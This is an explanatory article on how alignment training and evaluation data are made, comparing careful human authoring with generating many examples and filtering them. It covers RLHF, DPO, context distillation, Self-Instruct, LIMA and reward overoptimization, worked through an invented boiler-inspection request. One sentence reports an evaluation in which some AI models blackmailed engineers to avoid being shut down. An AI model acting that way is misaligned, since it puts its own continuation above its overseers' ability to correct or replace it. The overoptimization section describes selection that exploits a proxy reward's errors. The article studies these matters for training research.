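# Careful authoring versus generate-and-filter for alignment training and evaluation data

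## What are authoring and generate-and-filter?

Alignment data is the text developers use to teach a language model how to behave and to test what it learned. Most of it consists of requests paired with answers, or test questions with a rule for scoring the replies. Developers make it in two main ways. In authoring, someone writes each example for a stated purpose and revises it until it fits. In generate-and-filter, a model produces many candidate examples, and only those that pass a check are kept. Generate-and-filter costs far less per example, but experiments are needed to show whether it teaches a model the same things.

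### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog and replied with three more story assignments.

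Developers change this with further training on much smaller sets of chosen data. The simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses demonstrations, which are examples of the wanted response to a prompt. SFT adjusts the model to make each token of that response more probable. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, points out that SFT is limited because it trains the model only on good answers, without explicit feedback about worse ones.

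Preference comparisons supply that feedback. A preference comparison records that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses such records to train a reward model, also known as a preference model, which gives any response a score $r$. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

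$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

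Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the optimal model under RLHF's reward and penalty, then solved for the reward. The reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward model's score and trains directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Comparisons are appealing partly because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, people often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one.

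An alignment evaluation puts a model in chosen situations and scores whether it behaves as its developers wanted. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote one by hand for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. It has around two hundred pairs of responses, about fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour, and it scores how often the model favours the better response. Other evaluations place the model in a scene and record what it does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional dilemmas in which some models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Many tests have an answer key, which gives the answers counted as correct. To get hard questions, test makers sometimes use adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that chosen models get wrong. A good score is still indirect evidence, and Anthropic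 says that evaluations like Petri, its automated auditing tool, are only proxies for misalignment in the real world.

### Who writes, and who decides

Making alignment training or evaluation data requires deciding who or what writes the prompts, writes the responses, and chooses which examples to keep. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) similarly describes alignment datasets as prompts, a strategy for producing candidate responses, and an evaluator that judges those responses.

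In authoring, the author writes the response, often writes the prompt too, and decides when the example is good enough. In generate-and-filter, a generator (a model together with its prompt) writes the responses and frequently the prompts as well. The decision falls to a filter, which can be any rule, person or model. A common choice is a judge, a language model with instructions to grade or compare outputs. Jiang writes the operation as a threshold on a quality score $s$: from a dataset $D$, keep

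$$D' = \{(x, y) \in D : s(x, y) \geq \tau\}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\tau$ the lowest passing score. The share of candidates that pass is the acceptance rate.

Rewriting starts from a generated example, which someone then edits to improve it instead of only accepting or rejecting it. It counts as authoring because the editor writes with a purpose.

A person or a model can fill any of these roles. A person who reads eight samples and picks three is filtering. A model that drafts an answer, compares it with a written principle and revises it is authoring. The first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI works this way. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model revises its answer repeatedly, each time against one principle from a written list, and then trains on the final version. Synthetic data, meaning training or test data that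 a model wrote, can therefore come from either method.

### One request, three methods

In an invented example, a user runs a laundry with a steam boiler whose pressure relief valve sticks. An inspector is coming on Thursday, and the user asks for help wording the maintenance log so that the inspector does not notice the fault.

An author starts from an aim, say: refuse to hide the fault, deal with the danger first, and help with whatever made hiding it tempting. The first draft refuses and then lectures. The author cuts the lecture, notices that the draft leaves the boiler running, and after another pass has this:

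> I won't help word the log so that the inspector misses this. If that valve sticks shut, the boiler can burst, so you should take the boiler out of service today and get a qualified technician to test or replace the valve. If the part won't arrive by Thursday, you should tell the inspector before she starts and show her the fault report and the order for the part. I can draft a note to her now. When did you first see the valve stick?

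For generate-and-filter, a generator answers the same request eight times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the answers differ. The judge's one-line rule is to accept an answer if it declines to hide the fault and offers some honest help.

| Sample | What the answer does | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses in one sentence and stops | Reject: no help |
| 2 | Refuses; says to repair the valve and be honest with the inspector | Accept |
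| 3 | Writes a log entry: "Valve serviced, no issues" | Reject: hides the fault |
| 4 | Refuses; four paragraphs on integrity, then "consult a professional" | Accept |
| 5 | Suggests having the boiler off on Thursday so that nobody tests the valve | Reject: hides the fault |
| 6 | Refuses; recommends a repair; adds that the log can call it a "routine adjustment" | Accept |
| 7 | Asks which country the user is in and goes no further | Reject: does not answer |
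| 8 | States that it cannot discuss inspections | Reject: no help |

Three of the eight samples pass, an acceptance rate of 37.5 per cent. Sample 6 should have failed because the phrase "routine adjustment" hides the fault, but the refusal led the judge to miss this. Sample 4 satisfies the rule, though few developers would want a model that talks like that. None of the eight includes advice to take the boiler out of service for safety, so the data would lack that advice however the judge ruled.

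The same samples could be turned into preference comparisons, such as "sample 2 is better than sample 3." Both answers then stay in the dataset, and the judge only ranks them.

For rewriting, an editor might pick sample 2, which reads in full: "I can't help hide a fault from an inspector. You should get the valve repaired and be honest with her." The refusal is fine. The editor adds the missing danger and something to do if the repair is late:

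> I can't help hide a fault from an inspector. The boiler isn't safe to use until someone has repaired the valve, because it can burst if the valve sticks shut. If the repair won't be done by Thursday, I'd tell the inspector when she arrives and show her the booking.

It is plainer than the composed answer but has most of its substance. An editor could have fixed sample 1 in the same way, but the filter discarded it.

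### Prompt removal

A developer can also improve the candidates before filtering them. Suppose the developer adds an instruction to the boiler request: "If someone could get hurt, deal with that first. Never help hide a fault; help the user repair or report it." More of the generator's samples will probably include advice to shut the boiler down. The developer then deletes the instruction and trains the model on the original request paired with those answers, so that the model learns to answer that way without the instruction. This method is called prompt removal or context distillation.

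Askell and colleagues introduced the technique in a form that involves no sampled answers. Their prompt $C$ was a set of fourteen invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, with an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. They trained the model to give the same token probabilities without the prompt as the original model gave with it, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

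Here $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $X$ is text from a large corpus, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first.

Plain fine-tuning on the prompt would have taught the model something else, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with a list of the numbers 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list has only learned that such lists are common, so it wouldn't predict 64 as the first number.

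The match was close but imperfect, with contractors preferring the model with the prompt still in place about 53 per cent of the time. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) states that, in theory, context distillation can at best reproduce the original model with its prompt. A developer can go further by filtering or rewriting the answers before training on them.

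### From InstructGPT to Self-Instruct

To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that people wrote. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, which it graded partly on the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set had 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 from the contractors and 1,430 from customers. These counts somewhat overstate how much people wrote, because the team made several training items from a single instruction by varying its worked examples.

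In the next stage, contractors judged model outputs. They ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,207 training prompts, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs of outputs. Ouyang and colleagues also suggested that contractors could edit model responses to improve them, which would be rewriting.

InstructGPT was mainly a project about following instructions. Contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, and the team marked only 0.9 per cent of the SFT training prompts as sensitive. A contractor who took that priority literally could have written a false log entry for the laundry owner. Good results from such data are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would work for safety behaviour.

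In December of the same year Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, handed most of the writing to GPT-3. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked instance, and then ran a loop:

1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, normally six by people and two from earlier rounds, and let it continue the list.
2. Have GPT-3 sort the new instructions into classification tasks and others.
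3. Have GPT-3 write an input and an output for each. For classification it writes the label first, because otherwise the inputs lean towards one label: for the task of detecting grammar errors, it mostly wrote correct sentences.
4. Filter, and add the surviving tasks to the pool.

The filters were simple. One kept a new instruction only if its overlap with every existing instruction was below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. Others removed instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", instructions that were too long or too short, duplicate instances, identical inputs with different outputs, and outputs that repeated the input.

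This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances for about $600. None of the rules tests whether an answer is right. When one of the researchers checked 200 instances by hand, 92 per cent had a valid instruction, but only 58 per cent had an acceptable output, and 54 per cent were valid in every part. Even so, GPT-3 trained on this data came within five percentage points of an early InstructGPT in a human evaluation of instruction-following. Much of the industry has since moved to synthetic training data, and developers now also use models to write tests.

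### Cost, and who reads the data

Writing by hand is slow. Jiang cites Dolly, a set of 15,000 instruction-response pairs that employees of the software company Databricks wrote without help from the web or AI, as high in quality but limited in scale by the labour. An instance in Self-Instruct cost less than a cent to generate. Human judgments also cost more than a model's. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten, and a model's label at under a cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from a model. Rejected candidates cost money too, but at the boiler example's acceptance rate, a kept answer takes fewer than three samples on average, so they barely reduce the difference.

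Neither method guarantees that anyone knows what is in the finished dataset. One person spending thirty seconds on each of Self-Instruct's 82,439 instances would need about 17 working weeks to read them all, and the manual check covered roughly one in 400. Human work spreads the reading over many people, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeller each, for reasons of cost. Later datasets are much larger. Lambert puts OpenThoughts 3, a synthetic dataset for training reasoning, at around 10 billion tokens, which would take roughly 250 working years to read at an ordinary speed. Anyone who trains on a dataset of that size has to rely on spot checks and trust in the process that made it.

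## How far can a filter move a dataset?

All eight boiler samples lacked the safety advice, and no judge could have added it. The limit is less strict when the generator sometimes produces a response. A filter can then make that response more common, but only in proportion to how often the generator already produces it.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a generator gives response $y$ with probability $p(y)$, and a filter accepts $y$ with probability $a(y)$. The kept data then follow

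$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_y p(y)\,a(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptance rate. Dividing by $\alpha$ only makes the probabilities add up to one again. If $p(y)$ is zero, so is $q(y)$. And because $a(y)$ can't exceed 1, no response can become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was. The boiler judge accepted three samples in eight, so it could multiply the frequency of any answer by 2.7 at most.

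The usual measure of the overall shift is the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over the kept data. If a filter gives each response a fixed yes or no, $q/p$ is $1/\alpha$ for everything it keeps, so the divergence is exactly $\log(1/\alpha)$ and depends only on how much the filter removes. A filter that keeps half the samples shifts the data by one bit, whether it removes the worst half or the longest half.

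Another common filter draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-$n$ sampling. Its divergence is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 8$ this comes to 1.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), against 2.1 for a filter that keeps the top eighth of all responses. Best-of-eight moves the data less because it has to return something even when all eight samples are poor. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many earlier papers had treated it as the exact divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The divergence never passes $\log 2$ however large $n$ gets, because selection can at most return the better output every time. For long answers, which almost never repeat, the formula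 is close to exact.

Extra samples improve the result slowly because the gain depends on the logarithm of their number. If response quality follows a normal distribution and the scores are perfect, the best of eight responses is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand is 3.2.

### When the wanted behaviour is rare

A filter's mistakes matter most when good samples are scarce. Suppose a filter passes 95 per cent of good samples and 5 per cent of bad ones. If 1 sample in 1,000 shows the wanted behaviour, then 100,000 samples include 100 good ones and 99,900 bad ones. The filter keeps 95 of the good and 4,995 of the bad, so only about 1.9 per cent of the kept data is good. If 1 sample in 5 is good, the same filter produces a dataset that is about 83 per cent good.

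| Good samples from the generator | Good share of kept data | Samples needed to keep 1,000 good examples | Bad examples kept with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 1,053,000 | 52,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 105,000 | 5,200 |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 21,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5 | 83% | 5,300 | 210 |

The filter multiplies the odds of a good sample by 95/5, or 19, whatever the starting odds. A second filter with the same error rates would multiply them by 19 again and raise the share of good samples in the top row to about 27 per cent, but only if its errors were independent of the first filter's. Judges with similar instructions tend to miss similar things, and both could easily miss "routine adjustment" in sample 6.

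Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved that the 50 per cent row is a sharp threshold in one simple setting. A linear classifier learns to sort points into two classes, using labels that another model supplied and a filter checked. Let $\phi$ be the chance that the filter keeps a correct label and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the classifier ends up perfect if the generator's error rate is below

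$$p^\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and wrong on every point if the error rate is above it. For the filter in the table, $p^\star$ is 95 per cent.

Errors in demonstrations do more harm than errors in labels. A classifier with two options can still learn the right answer when most of its labels are correct, but a language model that closely imitates data that is 83 per cent good would still give the bad kind of answer about one time in six.

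### Bits from choosing and bits from writing

The limit can also be expressed in bits. An accept-or-reject decision carries at most one bit, and a choice among $n$ candidates carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so picking the best of eight carries at most three. A written answer can carry far more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about 3 bits per token for training text. At that rate, the author's boiler answer of roughly 100 tokens carries about 300 bits, and finding that exact text by selection alone would take roughly $2^{300}$ samples.

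The comparison overstates the advantage of authoring, though, because most of those 300 bits settle wording that nobody cares about. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that a demonstration doesn't mark which of its features matter, so a model trained with SFT has to learn them all. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, every bit of reward concerns success. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on school maths problems while adjusting only 13 trainable numbers. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 76 to 91 per cent, while SFT raised it to 83.

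Small amounts of information also add up. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, estimates that a run on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each yields 320,000 bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, suggests that so few bits are enough because the pretrained model is already close to the wanted behaviour. Rewards can't teach a model a language from scratch, and a model that never succeeds at a task learns almost nothing from them. In the boiler case, it takes a bit or two to select an honest refusal over a false log entry. It takes many more to specify that the answer should deal with the danger first, then the inspector, then the order for the part, unless the generator already tends to write that way.

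### What a good filter can do

In principle, a filter can correct a generator's distribution completely, provided the generator gives every wanted response some probability. The filter is a second source of information, so the filtered data can hold information the model never took in, contrary to a common objection to synthetic data. Suppose the generator samples from $p(y)$ and a developer wants data with distribution $t(y)$. If the filter accepts each response with probability proportional to $t(y)/p(y)$, the kept data follow $t$ exactly. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. It can require discarding most of the samples. If some wanted response is a thousand times rarer in $p$ than in $t$, the filter has to reject, on average, at least 999 of every 1,000 samples.

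Models often produce good answers that they can't pick out themselves. Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices. When it listed 50 candidate answers, at least one was within 1 per cent of the truth for 60.4 per cent of the matrices. The candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2 per cent. A new model trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the original model. When a perfect check filtered the training answers, accuracy nearly doubled. Even a check that kept all the right answers but let through about half of the wrong ones was enough to match the original model.

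Their experiment on news summaries shows how hard it is to find such a check outside mathematics. Llama-2, a language model from Meta, wrote the summaries, and three different filters chose among them. A version of the newer Llama-3 was better at summarizing, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on a random sample. Training on Llama-2's own selections produced a model better than the generator. Feng and colleagues attribute this to new information in the articles, since the generator had trained on only an eighth of them. The best filter kept the summaries closest to professionally written ones. Training on an eighth of the generated summaries, chosen this way, worked better than training on the entire human-written set, but the filter needed the human summaries to make its choice.

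harsimony (2022), in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "the quality of the filter determines the upper-bound of performance". Once a model writes stories that all look equally good to the filter, filtering can't improve them further. In a comment on the post, the writer Gwern calls this too narrow and asks instead where new information comes from. A Go program can improve by playing against itself because the rules of the game determine who won. French has no equivalent check, so a model that never learned the gender of a noun won't find it by sampling more French. Training on its own output can only bring out what the model already knew, which Gwern calls a trick that works once.

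Alignment data mostly resembles the French case. No simulator can compute the right answer to give the laundry owner, so the information has to come from whoever writes the judge's instructions or from the judge's existing knowledge. For this kind of data, harsimony's ceiling seems about right.

### Repeated rounds

Developers can repeat the cycle, training each new model on the previous one's output. Without a filter or fresh data, quality and variety tend to decline, which researchers call model collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times. The digits degraded badly without a filter, but with one the model came to draw sharp digits, comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 originals.

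Yi and colleagues also proved that in linear regression, where the task is to estimate a set of unknown coefficients, the estimate converges to the centre of the range that the filter treats as plausible. A stricter filter changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to. If that centre differs from the true coefficients, the early gains level off and may reverse.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed filters that express a preference. In each round the model produces $K$ samples, and a user picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the sample's reward. The next model trains on the picks. When $K$ is large,

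$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

After $t$ rounds this is the distribution that RLHF aims for with a penalty of strength $1/t$, so each further round amounts to loosening the penalty. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-reward responses that the first model could produce, in their original proportions, and even responses that were almost as good disappear.

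When real data is mixed in at every round, the expected reward still ends up higher than it was in the real data. The divergence from the real data stays bounded if filtered samples make up less than $1/K$ of the mix, where $K$ is the number of samples the filter chooses from. With $K = 4$ and one-sixth filtered data, the bound is 0.92 nats.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on small photographs in ten classes, such as planes, birds and ships. They favoured images that a classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the class. The class proportions grew steadily more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Adding real images kept the proportions roughly equal. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes this remedy as only a partial fix for lost diversity and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards. *Self-Consuming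 Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds that users' tastes may drift towards whatever the model produces, which would change the filter too.

### Selecting too hard

With an imperfect filter, even a single round can go too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human judgments were too expensive in the numbers they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then selected responses by proxy score and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-$n$, with $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

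$$R(d) = d\,(A - B\,d)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fitted constants. The peak is at $d = A/2B$, and by $d = A/B$ the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it held when they went on to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$.

Random error explains only part of this. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of any gain in the score is noise, but true quality still rises, just more slowly. For true quality to fall, the errors must depart from this model, for example if the proxy badly overrates certain unusual responses.

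Later work found the same problem without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), models trained with DPO and related methods also peak and decline, and correcting for the length of responses doesn't cure it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth going. With $M$ preference comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

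$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, the comparisons provide no further guidance, and more optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In the experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain did follow $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. A gold model again replaced human judges, so the results don't reflect anything peculiar to human judgment.

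### Changing the generator

Every limit so far is relative to $p$, the generator's distribution, which a developer can change by changing the prompt. Suppose the added instruction from the boiler example ("If someone could get hurt, deal with that first...") raises the share of good samples from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. The odds improve about 250-fold, from 1:999 to 1:4, compared with 19-fold from the filter. The same filter now yields data that is 83 per cent good, from 5,300 samples instead of a million. These numbers are invented, but Kutasov and colleagues have measured the effect of such a change on a real alignment failure.

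Prompts can work this well because a model can often do things that it rarely does by default. Gwern makes this point in a comment about requests to translate or to reason step by step, which bring out abilities that careless prompting hides. If the model never learned a fact, the developer has to include it in the prompt.

Changing the prompt is also a step towards authoring, because an instruction affects the text as the model writes it, while a filter's criteria apply to text that already exists. The developer has to decide what a good answer to the laundry owner contains, put that into words, read the samples and revise the instruction when the samples are wrong. This is composing and revising towards an aim, although the developer edits the instruction and not the answers. Rewriting goes further because it changes the answer itself. The editor who added "it can burst if the valve sticks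 shut" to sample 2 could do so even if the generator had never written those words.

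## Can a small, carefully made training set match a large one?

An editor who rewrites every answer produces far fewer examples than a filter, so the case for authoring depends partly on how many examples a model needs. About a thousand good demonstrations can teach a pretrained model to answer users in a way they like, but skills such as mathematics keep improving with many more examples. However, most of the evidence compares ways of choosing existing examples, and very little compares choosing examples with writing them.

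### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter pretrained model LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning. They took 400 questions with their answers from Stack Exchange sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems that Reddit users had written from prompts, and 50 tasks from an existing research dataset. They wrote the other 200 examples themselves, in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant.

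To curate the Stack Exchange examples, Zhou and colleagues picked highly rated questions and took the top answer if its score was at least 10. They dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. The examples they wrote themselves make up a fifth of the set but only about a tenth of the response text. LIMA is therefore mostly a filtered dataset, and it differs from generate-and-filter mainly because people wrote the candidates.

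Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other systems, in pairs. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's for 43 per cent of prompts, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, for 65 per cent. The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative because both systems started from the same pretrained model. Stanford researchers generated Alpaca's 52,000 training examples using Self-Instruct's techniques with a later OpenAI model. Workers preferred LIMA's answers more often than Alpaca's. But the two datasets differ in much more than size. People wrote almost all of LIMA's training responses, which average nearly 700 tokens, far longer than a typical Alpaca response.

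Zhou and colleagues took the results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

LIMA's smaller experiments support the same conclusion. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of answers from a seven-billion-parameter model trained on different datasets, using a scale of 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the grade by half a point, but making the filtered set up to 16 times larger brought no improvement. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45 to 76 per cent. The model probably had most of this ability already, since 30 conversations seem too few to teach it to converse.

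### AlpaGasus, long answers and random subsets

Later the same year, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, replaced the human curators with ChatGPT, which rated the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples rated 4.5 or more. This acceptance rate of about 18 per cent shifts the data by 2.5 bits. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the kept examples beat the one trained on all of Alpaca on four sets of test prompts. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples, so the choice of examples mattered.

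AlpaGasus is weaker evidence that a small set is enough. When Chen and colleagues trained on random subsets of the accepted examples, results improved as the subsets grew from 3,000 to 6,000 to 9,000, and it took about 6,000 to match the full Alpaca set. Removing bad examples helped, but so did having more good ones. Using the same judge to cut the hand-written Dolly dataset from 15,000 examples to 2,996 also improved it, so human authorship alone evidently doesn't make every example useful.

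As a side effect, the filter removed 88 per cent of the coding examples, compared with 82 per cent of all examples, leaving only 85 coding examples. The resulting model showed no advantage in coding.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used a much cruder rule and kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. The resulting model beat one trained on LIMA's examples on 46 per cent of test prompts and lost on 28 per cent. It also beat a model trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated highest. Most of the longest examples had a rating of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus's filter would have discarded them.

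GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers. But the models trained on LIMA and on the longest examples wrote answers of similar length, so length can't explain the result between them. Zhao and colleagues also had people compare the longest-example model with the one trained on all of Alpaca, and told them to ignore length. They preferred the longest-example model in 71 per cent of 425 comparisons.

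Zhao and colleagues also tested rewriting by having GPT-3.5 criticise each of the 1,000 long responses and then write a better version. Across three pretrained models, the rewritten set beat LIMA for 60 per cent of prompts and lost for 20 per cent, whereas the original long responses did not beat LIMA on one of the three. Since the prompts and the number of examples stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that rewriting helps beyond selection alone. But the instructions to GPT-3.5 suggested bullet points and more detail, so part of the gain may come from presentation that judges like.

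With much larger pools, elaborate selection methods may do little better than random selection. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used six methods to select 10,000 examples from each of two pools, one with over a million examples and one with about 440,000. It compared each method with five random draws on tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. No method consistently beat random selection by more than one point, and some did worse than the worst random draw. One scoring method mostly selected very short instructions, and another selected simple questions with long answers.

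Xia and colleagues didn't test an outside judge like ChatGPT because they considered it too expensive at that scale, so their results don't refute AlpaGasus. A judge may well help with a dataset like Alpaca, which has many wrong answers, even if other scoring methods add nothing on better or more varied data. A small random sample also didn't match the whole pool. Llama-3 8B averaged 57.2 after training on all of the larger pool and 54.0 after training on the best random sample.

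### Style needs few examples, but skills need more

LIMA's plateau came from one kind of data and a grade for helpfulness. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, looked for a plateau on tests with right answers. They trained models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following or questions that take several steps to answer. Scores followed a power law,

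$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ the number of examples and $b$ a constant fitted for each model and task. If $b$ were 4, for example, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.8. The law can't hold indefinitely, because no score can pass 100 per cent, but it shows no sign of stopping at a thousand examples.

They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training sets grew to their full size of several thousand. LIMA's plateau fits this pattern if ChatGPT's helpfulness grades mostly reflected style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly argues that much of the difference between a pretrained model and its chat version lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but that reasoning may be less superficial.

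Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides disagree partly because the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They restate it in terms of program length. For a task $T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, let

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

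This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ when it can use the model. The program has to contain whatever adapts the model to the task, such as training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes $C$ small for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program.

On some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. At the earlier figure of 3 bits per token, LIMA's 750,000 tokens would come to about 280 kilobytes, so a thousand examples could plausibly be enough. But reaching the best scores with a model that had only been pretrained took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the usual further training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. These results partly support both sides, because a small amount of information can greatly improve a pretrained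 model, but the remaining improvement takes much more.

None of this shows how much data a model needs to behave safely. Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied mathematics, translation and instruction-following, and they write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. They also measure only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, which can be enormous.

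### Small sets for reasoning

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. It solved 57.1 per cent of problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, compared with 6.5 per cent for an earlier model trained on about a hundred times as many examples. Extending LIMA's explanation, they suggest that a few good demonstrations can bring out a model's ability if it learned the mathematics in pretraining and has room to reason at length.

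The 817 problems came from a pool of tens of millions. Ye and colleagues first removed every problem that a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. From the rest, they kept problems on which much stronger reasoning models also had low success rates, then balanced the topics. This left fewer than one problem in 12,000. The final training run took little compute, but it depended on a huge pool of existing problems and many attempts by other models to solve them.

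Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that large datasets still gave better results than small ones when used to train the same seven-billion-parameter model. Their set of 1.2 million examples, OpenThoughts3, led to higher scores in mathematics, coding and science than LIMO or s1.1, another curated set of about 1,000 examples. Size wasn't the whole reason, since their previous dataset already had about a million examples and switching to OpenThoughts3 still raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 38.7 to 53.3 per cent.

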